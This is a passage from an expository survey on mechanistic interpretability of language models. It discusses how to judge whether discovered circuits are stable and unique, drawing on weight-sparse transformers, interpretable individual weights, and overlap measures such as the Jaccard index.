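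A vote with a high threshold would discard both edges in either case. Take the earlier example of a behaviour with ten redundant pairs of edges and 30 edges that have no substitute. If each search picks one edge at random from each pair, a 95 percent vote keeps the 30 edges and drops all 20 paired edges. The resulting circuit is stable but doesn't work, because it has neither edge from any pair. A lower threshold can help when the variation is mostly noise. In Pythia, the edges shared by all 15 circuits did poorly alone, but adding the edges found in most of the conditions restored almost all the missing accuracy.

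Description length could replace the arbitrary threshold for including an edge. Picking out one of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges takes about 15 bits, so an edge would belong in the circuit only if it saved more than 15 bits in describing the model's outputs. The analyst would still have to choose the prompts, and with more prompts, weaker edges would save enough bits to be included. Two interchangeable edges would also save the same number of bits, so the analyst could not use description length to choose between them.

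### Training models to have smaller circuits

Another option is to train a model with less superposition. Chen, Jin and colleagues attribute the existence of many faithful circuits to superposition. If they are right, such a model should have fewer of them.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections and it was harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

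They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. To isolate a circuit, they gave every node an on/off switch and trained the switches to keep the error low with as few nodes as possible. Each node was a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a single point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. Switching a node off fixed its activation at its average over the training data. At the same error, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text equally well.

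The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP block detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections in total, including the 9 in the circuit.

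A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list too early. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they may use a similar method.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar test on a second task had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary, and two chosen examples don't show that a dense model has the same circuit as its sparse partner.

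Sparser models also predict text less well for a fixed total number of weights. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to match a dense one, and the researchers have not kept circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models to perform as well as the best dense ones.

Small circuits are easier to read, but they are not necessarily unique or stable. Gao and colleagues had to merge some apparently redundant nodes by hand, so sparse training had not removed all redundancy. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) searched for circuits in three of their published models and found that circuits for differently worded prompts overlapped little, in both the sparse models and the dense one. Those circuits contained about 5 percent of all edges, probably far more than the tasks needed, so some of the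 difference may come from unimportant edges. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a median of 12 neurons was enough to reach a faithfulness of 0.95 on a single prompt. The paper calls compact circuits a stable property of the model, but this refers to their size, and different prompts could still use different neurons.

Individual weights in sparse models are easier to interpret, but most still have no simple description. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write a rule for when each weight matters. They accepted the rule if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 percent of its effect on new text, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25 percent. Reliable rules existed for 15 and 9.6 percent of the nonzero weights they sampled in two sparse models, compared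 with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense ones. Sparse training makes a model's parts more meaningful, which supports the realist view, but it doesn't show that each behaviour has only one circuit.

### Stable but uninformative circuits

It is easy to design a perfectly stable search. One that returned every MLP block for every prompt would always have a Jaccard index of 1. It would meet the threshold of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues suggest, and Mahale's filing criterion too, because its description would never change. But it would reveal nothing about how the model does any particular task. Real searches can come close to this. Li and Subramani found that most of the components shared by the circuits for all six of their tasks were MLP blocks.

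Size alone can also make circuits look stable. If two random circuits each contain a fraction f of the edges, their expected Jaccard index is about

f / (2 − f)

This value is 0.05 for circuits with 10 percent of the edges and 0.82 for those with 90 percent, so two random circuits of the larger size would usually meet the threshold.

Analysts can detect both problems by comparing overlap within a task with overlap between tasks. Suppose the circuits for two tasks share 28 MLP blocks, and each also contains four attention heads that the other lacks. Repeated searches return the same circuit for each task, so stability is 1. But the Jaccard index between the tasks is 28/36, or 0.78, so most of the overlap within each task comes from blocks that both tasks use. Leaving out shared blocks before comparing circuits would show how reliably a search finds the heads specific to each task.

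Coarse descriptions are stable for a similar reason. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) compared circuits in three copies of a ten-layer transformer trained from different random starts. Each circuit was a set of routes that carry information from one position in the text to another. Of the 18 routes found, 17 appeared in all three circuits, whereas three random selections of this size would share only one or two. This is good evidence that the copies move information in the same way, but any model that solves the task has to get the relevant digits to the answer. The result doesn't show whether the copies do the same calculation once the digits arrive.

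A result is also shown to be stable only under the changes that the analyst tried. *Certified Circuits* varies the examples in its vote but keeps the ablation, metric and search method fixed. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) adds model sparsity to the factors it varies, with three copies of the model trained at each of five sparsity levels.

Uniqueness needs a different test, in which the analyst searches for a second circuit, as Chen, Jin and colleagues did by penalising the reuse of edges. If a thorough search finds no faithful alternative, that is some evidence that the first circuit is unique. Repeating the original search, even a thousand times, may only reproduce its biases.
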